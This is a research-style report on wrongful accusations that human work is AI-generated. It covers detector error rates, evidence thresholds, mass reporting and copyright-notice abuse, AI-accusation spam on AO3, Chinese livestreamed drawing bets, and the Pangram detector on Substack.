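Some accusations are clearly wrong. Filters at Ingram, a large American book distributor, mistakenly identified a book as AI-generated, according to a Publishers Weekly story relayed by ArtsJournal. The Pan African Review mentions a 2024 test in which the detector ZeroGPT rated the Declaration of Independence, written in 1776, as 97.93% AI-generated. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, told WIRED that the guild had heard of several people whose own writing a detector had judged AI-generated.

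Software made these errors, and somebody can check and correct its results. When a commenter wrongly accuses someone of using AI, usually no later finding clears the accused. Acknowledged errors are therefore a poor guide to how often people wrongly accuse others.

Pangram claims a false-positive rate of 0.01% for creative writing, according to 凤凰网. If that is correct, it would wrongly flag about ten out of 100,000 human manuscripts. That would be far better than any group of human readers described so far, but still serious for those ten writers, because a publisher who trusts the detector would have little reason to believe their denials.

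### What a community loses

People who expect accusations may change how they write. Campbell has stopped using em dashes and now puts deliberate mistakes into her comments, which she told WHYY she finds "painful". The mistakes may not help, because some participants in Kadoma and colleagues' study took grammar mistakes as a sign of a human writer, while others took them as a sign of AI. Such changes also leave the community with fewer well-written comments and less useful cues for recognising AI.

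Suspicion can limit what professional authors dare to publish. Andrea Bartz, a bestselling American novelist, has written a book about generative AI, due in 2027, that includes invented chatbot conversations and marketing copy in the style of a language model. She told WIRED that she worries readers will accuse her of using AI for those passages. She has also heard of writers who got a wave of bad reviews on Goodreads, a book review site, just because their work "read like" AI.

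Bartz mentions people who no longer want to read anything published after 2022 because it might contain AI text. This account is second-hand, and the number of readers who feel this way is unknown. If many did, honest new authors would lose the most, since they have no earlier books for such readers to buy.

The best evidence that rejection drives people away comes from Wikipedia and predates ChatGPT. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker and colleagues (2013) investigated why the number of active editors had been falling since 2007. The share of well-meaning newcomers had stayed about the same. But established editors, often using semi-automated tools, were rejecting more of the newcomers' early contributions, and those whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated the analysis on hundreds of other wikis and found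 a similar relationship.

These are correlations, and someone who makes a weak first edit might have left anyway. The studies also concern rejected edits, and an accusation of AI use might hurt more because it questions the person's honesty as well as their work. Newcomers are also less able to answer the accusation, because they don't have the years of pre-ChatGPT posts that long-standing members can point to. Communities that want to keep out AI text may therefore lose some of the human contributors they are trying to protect.

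### How strong should the evidence be?

A community that never acts will let through AI content that misleads readers and buyers, so it has to accept some risk of punishing innocent people. Decision theory gives a simple rule for how much. Let *p* be the probability that an item is AI-made, given all the evidence. Let *C*1 be the cost of penalising someone who did not use AI, and *C*2 the cost of letting an AI-made item pass. A penalty has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*1, and inaction has an expected cost of *p* × *C*2. The penalty is the better choice only if its expected cost is lower, which means:

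*p* > *C*1 / (*C*1 + *C*2)

If a wrongful penalty is nine times as costly as a miss, *p* has to exceed 90%.

Odds make it easier to work out how much evidence this takes. A 90% probability that an item is AI-made means odds of 9:1. On a forum where a tenth of the items are AI-made, the odds before anyone has looked at an item are 1:9. Evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence occurs with AI items than with human ones. Raising the odds from 1:9 to 9:1 takes a likelihood ratio of 81.

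The r/RealOrAI community labeled 80% of AI posts and 33% of real ones as AI, so its "AI" verdict has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. Five independent verdicts this strong would have a combined ratio of about 81, but commenters' verdicts are rarely independent, so five people who agree provide much weaker evidence than that.

The frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' study were better judges, but their likelihood ratio of about 28 on the first 60 articles was still only roughly a third of what the rule requires. Their majority vote might meet the standard, but they judged only 150 human-written articles, too few to be confident that their false-positive rate is low enough.

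The standard depends heavily on what the penalty is. The table uses hypothetical cost ratios to show how far it moves.

| Cost of a wrongful penalty, relative to a miss | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed if 10% of items are AI-made | Likelihood ratio needed if 50% are AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% | 2.25 | No evidence needed |
| Equal | 50% | 9 | 1 |
| 9 times | 90% | 81 | 9 |
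| 99 times | 99% | 891 | 99 |

A private question about how someone made a picture takes an innocent artist a few minutes to answer and causes some annoyance. It might belong in the first row, where a verdict like r/RealOrAI's is just strong enough to act on. A permanent ban or a cancelled book contract belongs much further down. Even a mild request is a burden, though. Rasenberger considers it unreasonable to make authors supply extra proof that they are human, and someone who receives such requests every week, as Campbell might, would probably agree.

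The rule also leaves open whose losses count. According to SmarterArticles, American copyright law does not protect material that a machine generated without enough human authorship. A publisher that pays two million dollars for a novel might therefore be unable to stop others from copying parts of it. Failing to detect machine-written text could be very expensive for the publisher, while wrongly withdrawing a book loses it only one title among many and mostly harms the author. A publisher or agency that considers only its own losses could sensibly drop a writer who is probably innocent, even though this would be the wrong decision if the writer's losses counted equally.

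When a detector's false positive rate differs between groups, a flag is weaker evidence against people in the group with the higher rate. In Chambers and Kelley's second test, the detector flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the rest. If all those posts were human-written and the detector caught AI text equally well in both groups, a flag would be about 30% weaker as evidence against someone from an autism forum. A moderator who treated all flags alike would wrongly penalise a larger share of the people in those forums.

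## How are reports and accusations used as weapons?

A false report can harm a writer or an artist even if nobody believes the work is machine-made, as long as it leads a platform to hide the work or suspend the account. Researchers have studied people who abuse reporting tools in disputes over politics, fandom and copyright, but there is little direct evidence about people who do so by alleging AI use. The older research is relevant because accusers use much the same buttons and forms whatever they allege.

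### Why reporting tools invite abuse

*What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) describes two functions of the flag on social media. Flags help a platform find objectionable material in an enormous collection of posts, and they let the platform's owner publicly justify removing something by pointing to user complaints. The owner can do this whether the complaints came from a whole community or from a dozen people who coordinated them.

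A flag also carries little information. *Reading list* (2014), a blog post, quotes Crawford and Gillespie's observation that a flag registers an objection but gives users little room to say how serious it is. Users cannot flag something as troubling but worth keeping. A moderator who sees 200 reports that a picture is AI-made therefore can't tell whether the users examined it or just followed a link and clicked a button. People who think the picture is genuine usually have no button for saying so.

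Reporting takes very little effort and carries very little risk for the accuser. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) describes how users of Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, could file a report in a few steps, as often as they liked, with no penalty for being wrong. The accused person has a much harder job, because they have to show that something did not happen. In *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026), Axios wishes "good luck" to anyone whose work sounds too much like the chatbot Claude, whether or not they used it.

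Platforms may also penalize someone before anyone has looked closely at the flagged post. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) explains that platforms review flagged items with a mix of software and human reviewers, who can remove a post or ban an account. The accuser usually stays hidden. Carolina Are (2024), in *Flagging as a silencing tool*, notes that people who flag content mostly don't learn whether it worked, and that people who lose their accounts can't be sure a flag was the reason. As a result, an artist can't point out that the accuser is a competitor, and researchers can't count how often this happens.

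Tools that are easy to abuse are not necessarily abused often. The Yahoo Answers researchers compared how many reports each user sent with how many of those the site upheld. The two numbers were highly correlated, and they concluded that users in general were not exploiting the system. This doesn't rule out abuse by organised groups, since a correlation across all users would hardly change if thirty people ganged up on one. The finding may also apply less to accusations of AI use, because moderators could recognise an abusive question by reading it, but often can't tell who wrote a story that way.

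### How ten accounts can hide a post

A simple model shows how much a small group can achieve. Suppose a platform hides any post that receives 15 reports, and a human-made post draws an average of 5 mistaken reports from readers who believe it is AI-generated. If readers report independently, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting individually unlikely events. The probability of exactly *k* reports is e^(−5) × 5^*k* / *k*!. Summing this over 15 or more reports gives about 0.02%, so the platform wrongly hides roughly one human-made post in 4,400.

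If ten people agree to report the same post, they need only five more reports from honest readers to trigger a penalty, and the probability of getting at least five is about 56%. A wrongful penalty is then about 2,500 times more likely than it would be without the coordinated reports.

The ten people reached 15 reports only because honestly mistaken readers supplied the rest, so a community that often mistakes human work for AI is easier to attack. If the post had drawn only one mistaken report on average, the ten would have reached 15 about 0.4% of the time.

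The platform could require more reports, but it would then miss more machine-made posts. The table uses an assumed average of 20 reports per machine-made post.

| Reports needed | Human-made post hidden, no attack | Hidden, 10 attackers | Hidden, 20 attackers | Machine-made post hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.02% | 56% | 100% | 90% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 3% | 100% | 53% |
| 25 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 56% | 16% |

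With a threshold of 25, ten attackers almost always fail, but the platform hides only 16% of machine-made posts instead of 90%. The attackers can restore their original chance of success by finding ten more accounts, which may not be difficult. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be kept until they looked old enough to be trusted. Meta treats them as part of the fraud problem and does not connect them with false reports, but a market in such accounts would serve either purpose.

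The model makes the threshold look more reliable than it is, for two reasons. First, popular posts have more readers who might report them by mistake. A human-made post with three times the audience would draw 15 mistaken reports on average, and the platform would hide it 53% of the time even without any malicious reports.

Second, some human work looks much more like AI output than the rest. If 90% of human-made posts averaged 4 mistaken reports and the other 10% averaged 14, the overall average would still be 5, but the platform would wrongly hide about 4.3% of all human-made posts instead of 0.02%. Nearly all the hidden posts would come from the group that averaged 14. An attacker who chose a target from that group would need very few accomplices.

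### Groups that report together

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published some of the most direct evidence of organised reporting. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) distinguishes mass reporting from brigading, in which people work together to harass or silence someone with large numbers of posts or comments.

Gleicher, then Meta's head of security policy, announced that the company had removed one network of each kind. The mass-reporting network, in Vietnam, targeted activists and other public critics of the government. Its members sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. A filter that detected only fake accounts would therefore have missed many of those used. The brigading network, in Italy and France, belonged to an anti-vaccination movement called V_V and flooded the posts of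 doctors, journalists and politicians with comments.

In 2023 Meta removed a network in Bolivia that it linked to the government and the ruling party. According to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023), the operators combined fake accounts with mass reporting to suppress opposition figures.

The evidence of coordination in these cases is good because Meta can see which accounts sent which complaints. But outsiders cannot check Meta's findings, and Gleicher's announcement does not include the number of people the Vietnamese network got removed.

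It is also hard to tell whether the problem has grown. Meta's *Security* page gives a total of more than 200 networks removed since 2017, but this combines mass reporting and brigading with espionage and covert propaganda. Mass reporting is not among the five subjects covered in the August 2026 threat report. Meta may have found less of it or just chosen to write about other things.

Groups outside government can also organise reporting. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) calls this "falsified abuse flagging" and cites activists who used flags to close porn performers' Instagram accounts and political groups that used them to remove their rivals' Facebook content.

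*Let's report our rivals* (Zhao and Chen, 2023) describes "anti-smear" campaigns in Chinese online fandoms, in which fans coordinate to report content they consider inappropriate. The coordination is public, but malice is less certain, because a fan may sincerely believe that a rude post about a favourite singer is defamatory and should be removed. Many sincere fans who report the same post on request can do as much damage as a few malicious ones.

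The consequences of a report can extend far beyond one post. In early 2020, China blocked Archive of Our Own (AO3), a volunteer-run library of fan fiction, allegedly because of actions by fans of the actor and singer Xiao Zhan. *Digital Fandoms and the 227 Incident* (Tan and Li, 2025) describes how angry AO3 users then tried to destroy Xiao's career. Their retaliation shows how a dispute over reporting can lead people to target someone who may have reported nothing.

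Targets are at a further disadvantage because their supporters rarely organise. *The Chilling* (2025), a study of online attacks on journalists, found coordination among attackers but not among supporters, which may partly explain why hostile comments outnumber supportive ones. A wrongly accused artist could have more sympathisers than enemies and still see mostly hostile comments. The researchers also note that most work on moderation deals with single posts. A moderator who judges each comment in a campaign separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

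Evidence from the targets is weaker. Are's *The assemblages of flagging and de-platforming against marginalised content creators* draws on interviews with Instagram and TikTok users who believed they had lost their accounts because of malicious flags. The interviews document emotional and financial harm. But the users had to infer that anyone had reported them maliciously, and in some cases the platform's own software may have removed their accounts without any report.

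### How often people abuse copyright notices

Copyright is one of the few areas where anyone has measured how many complaints are false. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), copyright holders can send a website a notice asking it to remove infringing material. Like an accusation of AI use, such a notice concerns where the material came from, which a moderator often can't tell by looking at the work.

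The best-known study of copyright takedown requests is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). An earlier article from the same project, *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015), drew on a representative sample of 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received during six months of 2013. More than 28% of the requests were questionable, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. Nearly 5% targeted the wrong work, and another 24% raised other concerns, such as whether the use was legal.

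A request can be questionable because of carelessness, so the 28% figure is not a rate of malicious abuse. It also doesn't apply to all copyright notices. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices studied came from a public archive and had mostly gone to Google, so they may not resemble those smaller sites receive.

The problems with a notice also depend on who sends it. Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) found that problems with automated notices were mostly in identifying the right work, while problems with notices from small copyright holders were mostly in the claim itself. AI accusations could follow a similar pattern. Someone who runs every post through a detector will pass on its mistakes, while someone with a grudge may have no real evidence.

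YouTube separates abuse from honest error in its copyright transparency report. It counts a request as abusive if its reviewers conclude that someone deliberately made a false claim of ownership to get a video removed. Anyone can use the public web form, but YouTube restricts access to its other removal tools. The table shows the results for July to December 2023.

| Tool | Access | Judged abusive | Invalid for other reasons | Content removed |
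|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Open to everyone | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Restricted | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% |
| Enterprise Webform | Restricted | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% |

Abusive claims have remained more common through YouTube's web form than through its other removal tools. In early 2021, YouTube classified 8.6% of web form claims as abusive, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. In 2025, the rate was still above 6%, more than ten times the rate for the other tools combined, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

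Uploaders challenged a little over 267,000 web form removals in 2025, or 9.9% of the total, which implies about 2.7 million removals. At a rate of 6%, the number of abusive requests was probably above 160,000.

These figures include only the abuse that YouTube's reviewers recognised. A false claim that fooled them appears in the table as "content removed", so the true rate must be somewhat higher. The comparison between tools also doesn't prove that restricting access makes people honest. YouTube gives the restricted tools to people and companies that have many works to protect and a relationship with YouTube to lose, and they might have behaved better on the open form too.

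YouTube's list of common abusers includes impersonators, people trying to remove criticism, people who pretend to have made a work first, and competitors who want to remove videos aimed at the same audience. The competitors are the closest measured parallel to an artist who reports a rival for using AI, although YouTube doesn't state how much of the abuse comes from them.

Vetting the accusers does little to prevent honest mistakes. In 2025, about 4,500 approved companies made 2.5 billion claims through YouTube's Content ID, a system that automatically compares uploaded videos with the companies' own material. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the claims and won about 67% of the disputes, or roughly 8.7 million. In an earlier case that YouTube describes, a news channel uploaded public-domain footage of a Mars rover as its own material. The system then made claims against everyone else who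 had used the footage, including NASA, which had filmed it.

An uploader can also fight a copyright claim in ways that someone accused of using AI usually cannot. Showing a licence can settle the matter, and if YouTube accepts the uploader's objection, it restores the video unless the claimant goes to court within ten business days. But YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of the objections it received in late 2023 to claimants, because the rest failed to meet the legal requirements or to explain the uploader's rights. A novelist accused of using AI has no comparable document to show, and there is no deadline by which the accuser must take the matter to court.

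AI has made complaints easier to write. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes AI-generated copyright notices about material that did not exist on its blogging services. The company received 838 unusable notices from one monitoring firm, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025. Judging from such firms' behaviour, Automattic suspects that clients pay them for each report, valid or not, which would make the motive greed rather than malice. But anyone could use the same software to write hundreds of differently worded accusations of AI use.

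### Automated accusations against fan-fiction writers

The clearest large-scale example of false AI accusations comes from the fanfiction site AO3. Around 1 April 2023, writers there began to receive comments such as "This work has been generated by HoloAI based on an algorithm." HoloAI is a writing tool, and other versions of the comment named its competitors. Robertson, in *Someone keeps accusing fanfiction authors of writing their fic with AI*, reported that month that the writers denied using AI and that some of the stories seemed to be older than the tools supposedly used to write them.

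The comments soon became more hostile. One told readers to scan the story with a detector called Winston AI and to "call out all AI-using cheaters". Robertson describes an author who was pleased to get a first-ever comment on a story, then opened it and found this message.

Nobody established who was responsible or why. Many authors suspected an April Fools' joke, but the comments continued. Others suspected advertising, although Robertson considered AO3 a poor place to advertise AI because so many members hate the technology. The comments didn't favour any particular fandom, which made targeted harassment unlikely. Robertson thought general trolling was the most plausible explanation. *AO3 Comment Bots*, a page on the fan-written wiki Fanlore, records another theory, that the sender wanted people to paste stories into detectors so that the detectors' makers could train on them.

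Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025) describes further waves of accusations after 2023 and concludes that many of the comments accusing authors of AI use were almost certainly AI-generated. These comments often promoted AI editors or detection services, which makes a commercial motive more plausible than it seemed at first.

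AO3's *Spotlight on Policy and Abuse*, last updated in March 2026, lists "AI Use Accusation Spam" among a dozen types of spam. Some of these spam comments claim that the sender "saw you remove the AI prompts from your work". The spammers often sign with the name of a real AO3 member, so an angry author may retaliate against someone who didn't send the comment. AO3 tells its users not to seek out the people named in such comments.

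There is strong evidence that the accusations were automated. Many unrelated authors received nearly identical comments, and AO3's staff treat the senders as bots. AO3 also calls all the accusations false, though it can't know how every accused story was written. The comments still aren't evidence of AI use, because the bots post them whether or not a story contains AI text. The motive is less certain. AO3 believes the spammers want to alarm or harass people, but it infers this from the comments, and nobody has publicly identified a sender.

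These bots also undermine sincere accusers, because an author who has received several automated accusations has good reason to ignore the next one, even if it comes from a reader with real evidence.

### When the accusation is partly right

A 2026 dispute on AO3 shows that harassment and accurate evidence can occur together. It concerned fan fiction about *Heated Rivalry*, a television series about two hockey players. Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic’s AI Reckoning* reports that several popular authors stopped posting or hid their stories in April because of harassment. Some hostile comments demanded faster updates, and others accused authors of using AI.

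OpalApparition, one of the most widely read authors in the fandom, was among the accused. The accusers cited weak evidence, such as how quickly the author posted and details they associated with Claude, including the number 47 and the name Marcus. The author denied using AI, stopped posting and received a lot of sympathy.

On 29 June, an anonymous group of fans published a 25-page document with much better evidence. When someone copies text directly from Claude into AO3's editor, the page's code can retain a distinctive trace. The group listed 38 works that contained this trace. It appeared twice in OpalApparition's story, and 122 and 402 times in two other stories.

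The trace shows that some text passed through Claude, but not whether Claude wrote or only edited it. A missing trace doesn't rule out Claude's use, since an author can avoid leaving one by pasting the text into another document first.

The people who wrote the document clearly worked together, but there is no evidence that they meant to harm anyone. They condemned harassment and said they wanted writers to disclose AI use. Critics replied that a public list of names would encourage harassment whatever the intent. More stories disappeared from public view in the following week, though Fansplaining does not establish how many writers left because of abuse and how many because they had been caught.

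The earlier accusers may have been at least partly right about OpalApparition. This doesn't justify their methods, because the same cues would have led them to accuse human authors who write quickly and like the name Marcus.

### Rivals and mass reporting in the art trade

In the Chinese art community that Shen and colleagues studied, mass reporting can follow a public accusation of AI use. Three of the 17 people they interviewed said that artists who lost the livestreamed drawing challenge also lost their certification on commission platforms after being mass-reported. Certification marks an artist as a professional, and one interviewee compared getting it to passing the civil service exam.

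This is some of the most direct evidence that people use mass reporting to punish suspected AI use, but it comes from interviews rather than platform records. It also does not show that the reports were false or malicious, because the people who sent them may have believed the vote, and some of the artists may have used AI.

Of the 11 interviewees who had accused someone, 8 sold art and could have gained customers by discrediting another artist. However, professional artists are also more likely to notice odd brushwork, and they have an honest reason to resent competitors who cheat. The interviews do not show that any of the 8 knew their accusation was false.

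The intermediary who holds the stakes and organises the vote in each challenge can be corrupt. Interviewees said some had taken bribes, received a percentage of the money or secretly worked for one side. One accused artist reported the online abuse she received to the police, who opened an administrative case for insult. The case is unusually good evidence of harassment, but it doesn't show whether the original accuser acted in bad faith.

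None of these cases shows an identified rival knowingly making a false accusation of AI use to take someone's work. Such cases probably exist, since many people abuse copyright forms for similar reasons. Platforms rarely reveal who complained, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that malicious accusations are rare.

### Dismissing real evidence as AI-made

An accusation of AI use can also protect the accuser. Someone who appears in a real but embarrassing photograph can claim that a machine made it. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend," which grows as people learn more about convincing fakes.

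In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit was AI-generated. Other photographs and videos of the event showed the same crowd, so the claim was false. It is less clear whether Trump knew this or was repeating a rumour he believed, and neither explanation requires assuming a coordinated campaign.

Dismissing real evidence is easier than ruining an artist, because the accuser only has to leave the audience unsure. Much of that doubt may come from people who are honestly mistaken. Members of r/RealOrAI mistook about a third of real photos for AI-generated ones. An ordinary audience with a similar error rate would doubt many genuine photos before anyone had a motive to deny them.

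One prominent case cannot show how often such denials succeed. The airport photograph was also unusually easy to defend because many people had recorded the same event from different positions. A witness with the only video of an assault would have no other recordings to support it.

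## Can the accused prove that they made the work?

Most artists and writers work alone, so they rarely have witnesses like the many people who photographed the crowd at the airport. Someone accused of using AI can offer drafts, files or a recording of the work in progress, or try to show that they have the skill to make such a work. Commission artists in China test this skill in public livestreamed challenges, which Shen and colleagues studied. Participants call such a challenge an "AI duidu", roughly a bet about AI.

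### How the drawing bet works

Shen and colleagues found their interviewees through Xiaohongshu, a social media platform where many of the disputes begin. All 17 were women, aged 18 to 32. Eleven had accused an artist, five had acted as intermediaries and three were accused artists. Two people had two of these roles.

According to one intermediary, people in the earliest contests asked a suspected artist to draw on camera, with no money involved. They later added stakes because the artist might otherwise walk away, and because an innocent artist deserved compensation. Neither side trusted the other with the money, so they needed a third person to hold it.

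A contest has four stages. It begins when someone voices a suspicion, often about a detail such as a necklace chain that breaks off or ears that don't match. Most people with doubts keep quiet, but a rude reply from the artist can turn a doubt into a challenge. Accused artists often propose the bet themselves.

The two sides then negotiate terms and choose an intermediary. The loser may owe a public apology instead of money. The accuser normally asks for a drawing that resembles the disputed picture in character, angle or style. In seven cases the accuser revealed the subject only after the stream began, so that the artist could not generate a picture in advance.

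In the third stage, the artist draws while viewers watch the screen. Stricter contests add a second camera that films the artist's hands and desk. Two hours became the usual length after some earlier sessions ran too long, though some streams have lasted overnight. Audiences range from three or four people to several thousand.

Finally, the intermediary opens an online vote. Voters usually have to be artists with a platform's certification or buyers who can show payment records, and some contests also require a minimum price or number of followers. Voters compare the finished pictures and how the artist sketches, picks colours and handles difficult details. In one recorded vote, 157 of 202 people (78%) decided the artist had used AI in the disputed picture. In another, where each side had staked 800 yuan, 252 of 287 (88%) reached the same verdict.

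These majorities are weaker evidence than they seem. Interviewees admitted that neither certification nor heavy spending guarantees that someone can recognize AI-made work. The 252 votes also represent far fewer than 252 independent opinions, because voters judge the same stream and can read the same live chat, where accusers and intermediaries sometimes muted viewers who disagreed.

### What the livestream measures

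Voters have to decide how the artist made an earlier picture, but the stream only shows them how well the artist draws now. Interviewees thought the contest worked best on people who lacked the skill to make the disputed picture, and one said that ten minutes of sketching could be enough. It works much less well on good artists who used AI to save time, because they can draw a similar picture by hand. In one famous case, the artist clearly had the ability, but many people still believed that AI had retouched the image.

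Suppose 100 artists accept the challenge, and 50 of them used AI. Thirty of those 50 cannot draw at the level of the disputed picture, and all 30 lose. The other 70 artists, 20 who used AI and 50 who did not, can draw that well, but a fifth of each group lose anyway because of nerves or hostile voters. Of the 44 losers, 34 used AI, so a loss is fairly good evidence against an artist whose ability is unknown. Among the 70 skilled artists, however, 29% of both the losers (4 of 14) and the winners (16 of 56) used AI. If people already know that an artist can draw that well, they learn nothing more about the disputed picture from the result.

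The accused can also cheat on the test by hiring a stand-in to draw or by copying from a reference outside the camera's view. In one dispute, the person negotiating through the accused artist's account turned out to be speaking for someone else.

An honest artist may draw badly during a live stream. One of the accused drew for four hours after a full day's work and said that mockery early in the stream had ruined their concentration. Some artists avoided correcting lines because they feared it would look suspicious. One contest limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. Participants changed the rules the day before a stream, during it or after the result. One artist had believed that finishing a drawing live would be enough to win, and learned only after losing that it was not.

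Accusers won 10 of the 20 votes that the interviewees had taken part in, though some votes may have been counted more than once. Another eight were cancelled and two were still in progress, so no artist had won any of them. One interviewee estimated that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves.

Another interviewee explained this as a selection effect, since people rarely challenge artists whose work has no visible problems. But accusers would also win most of the time if voters leaned towards finding artists guilty, or if innocent artists tended to withdraw. Nobody could check the votes against reliable knowledge of how the works were made. The interviews don't show which explanation is right either, because two of the three accused artists had lost and the third's contest never reached a vote.

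### Refusal, deterrence and harm

An artist can decline the bet, but many people will take that as a sign of guilt. One accuser cautioned against this inference because many artists are socially anxious. Liu, an artist and student journalist who has followed several contests, writes that people also presume guilt when an artist stays silent. Accusers face some pressure too, because others may dismiss them as slanderers if they refuse to bet.

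Liu says the stakes make people think before they accuse. That is plausible, since a comment costs nothing and a bet may cost several times the price of a picture. But accusers lose their money only if they lose the vote, whether or not the accusation is true. If both sides stake the same amount, an accuser with a better than even chance of winning the vote makes money on average. If accusers win nearly every vote, even one who doubts the accusation can expect to make money.

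Most of the interviewees still thought the practice was worthwhile, mainly as a deterrent. One described it as a filter, and another argued that public scrutiny makes it riskier to use AI quietly. On this view, the practice is worthwhile despite some wrong verdicts, as long as cheats fear the contest more than honest artists do. Cheats who cannot draw probably do, but a skilled artist who uses AI as a shortcut has little more to fear than an honest one, and anyone who loses can open a new account.

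Both groups are harmed. Interviewees described public ridicule, abandoned accounts and damaged mental health, and one worried about the many underage members. The community has several ways to punish a loser but hardly any way to repair the reputation of someone it wrongly accused. According to Liu, some illustrators proved their innocence but stopped posting art anyway because of the bullying. Shen and colleagues add that artists may avoid experimenting because a sudden change of style can attract suspicion.

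### Drafts, recordings and certificates

Before the bets became common, suspected artists shared layer files, which keep the parts of a digital drawing separate, or posted videos of themselves at work. Interviewees said such evidence lost credibility as it became easier to fake. It can also backfire. One accuser dismissed an artist's video because it began with clean line work rather than a draft, and another mentioned a layer file in which a highly finished element had no sketch beneath it.

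Writers can keep a version history, a record of changes that programs such as Google Docs save automatically. Illingworth recommends this, along with dated drafts and a log of any AI use, and argues that nobody can manufacture three weeks of edits after an accusation. This is a good argument when an outside service sets the timestamps, but dates on a writer's own computer are weaker evidence because the writer can change them.

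A version history is hard to invent afterwards, but someone who plans to deceive readers can stage one in advance by adding AI-written passages a few at a time and revising them. Keystroke recorders have the same weakness, because someone who retypes a chatbot's draft leaves a genuine typing record, as *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) points out.

A certificate of human authorship is only as reliable as the issuer's check. If the issuer relies on the author's word, the certificate may make lying riskier, but it adds no evidence about the work. If the issuer examines drafts or typing records, the certificate has the same weaknesses as that evidence. Commission platforms certify the artist instead of the picture, and Shen and colleagues' interviewees had seen suspected AI work even in selections reserved for certified artists.

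Good records still help an honest person, because faking them takes effort and most cheats probably won't bother. Missing records are much weaker evidence of guilt. If half of honest writers and nearly all dishonest ones have no usable drafts, then having no drafts has a likelihood ratio of about 2, slightly less than the 2.4 for an "AI" verdict from r/RealOrAI.

### Detectors as evidence

Readers can also check a text with an AI detector. According to McPhee (2026), in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*, the newsletter platform Substack added a button on 21 July 2026 that uses the detector Pangram to estimate how much of a post is AI text. The button, according to the announcement that Racket News quotes, works on posts, notes, comments and replies of more than 100 words and shows the result only to the person who requests it.

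Authors can publish a statement about how they work, and they can report or remove a scan they believe is mistaken. *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* argues that such a statement is at a disadvantage against the scan, because a percentage feels like hard evidence and a statement looks like a mere claim. Authors can also turn detection off, but Tech Trenches points out that readers then see a notice saying it is unavailable. Some readers may interpret that notice the way others interpret an artist's refusal to bet.

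Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, estimates the false-positive rate at roughly one in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*. The company claims a rate of one in 24,000 for a newer version, Pangram 4, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

Outside researchers have mostly confirmed that Pangram seldom mistakes human writing for AI. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on a University of Chicago study, reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, while some open-source detectors misjudged up to 78% of human texts. Other researchers have tested Pangram on writing that predates ChatGPT and is therefore almost certainly human. Visokay, Pan and colleagues used old web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), and Nakajima and Mizuno used abstracts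 from a scientific journal in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) covers applications to an American master's programme.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram version | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 web pages | 4 | 2 (0.01%) |
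| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | 3.3.2 | 1 (0.02%) |
| *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* | Essays from 2020 to 2022 | 3.1 | 0.0% to 0.1% a year |

Two mistakes in 20,100 pages are compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about one in 80,000 and one in 2,800, so the test is consistent with both of the company's figures. Smaller tests establish much less. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false positives among 200 human texts, but a detector that wrongly flagged about 1% of human texts would also produce none in a sample that size about one time in eight.

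The results also depend on the version of Pangram and on which labels count as AI use. A version that anyone can download flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 old web pages, about 8%. In the admissions data, Pangram labelled at most 0.1% of the old essays "AI" in any year. Each applicant had written at least five essays, so 0.2% to 0.5% of applicants had at least one with that label. If the university had also counted the "mixed" label as AI use, it would have suspected 6% to 12% of these applicants.

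### Why a low error rate still leaves many wrongful flags

If a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-written posts and readers scan 150 of an honest writer's posts in a year, that writer has about a 1.5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Among 10,000 such writers, there would be about 150 wrongful flags a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tested detectors on 99 authors, notes that several passages by one author are not fully independent, so some writers could be flagged repeatedly while most never are.

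Readers also choose what to scan, and they will probably pick posts that already sound like AI to them. The detector may be wrong about those posts more often than about a random sample. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* advises against scanning very short or formulaic text, but a Substack reader can scan any formulaic comment longer than 100 words.

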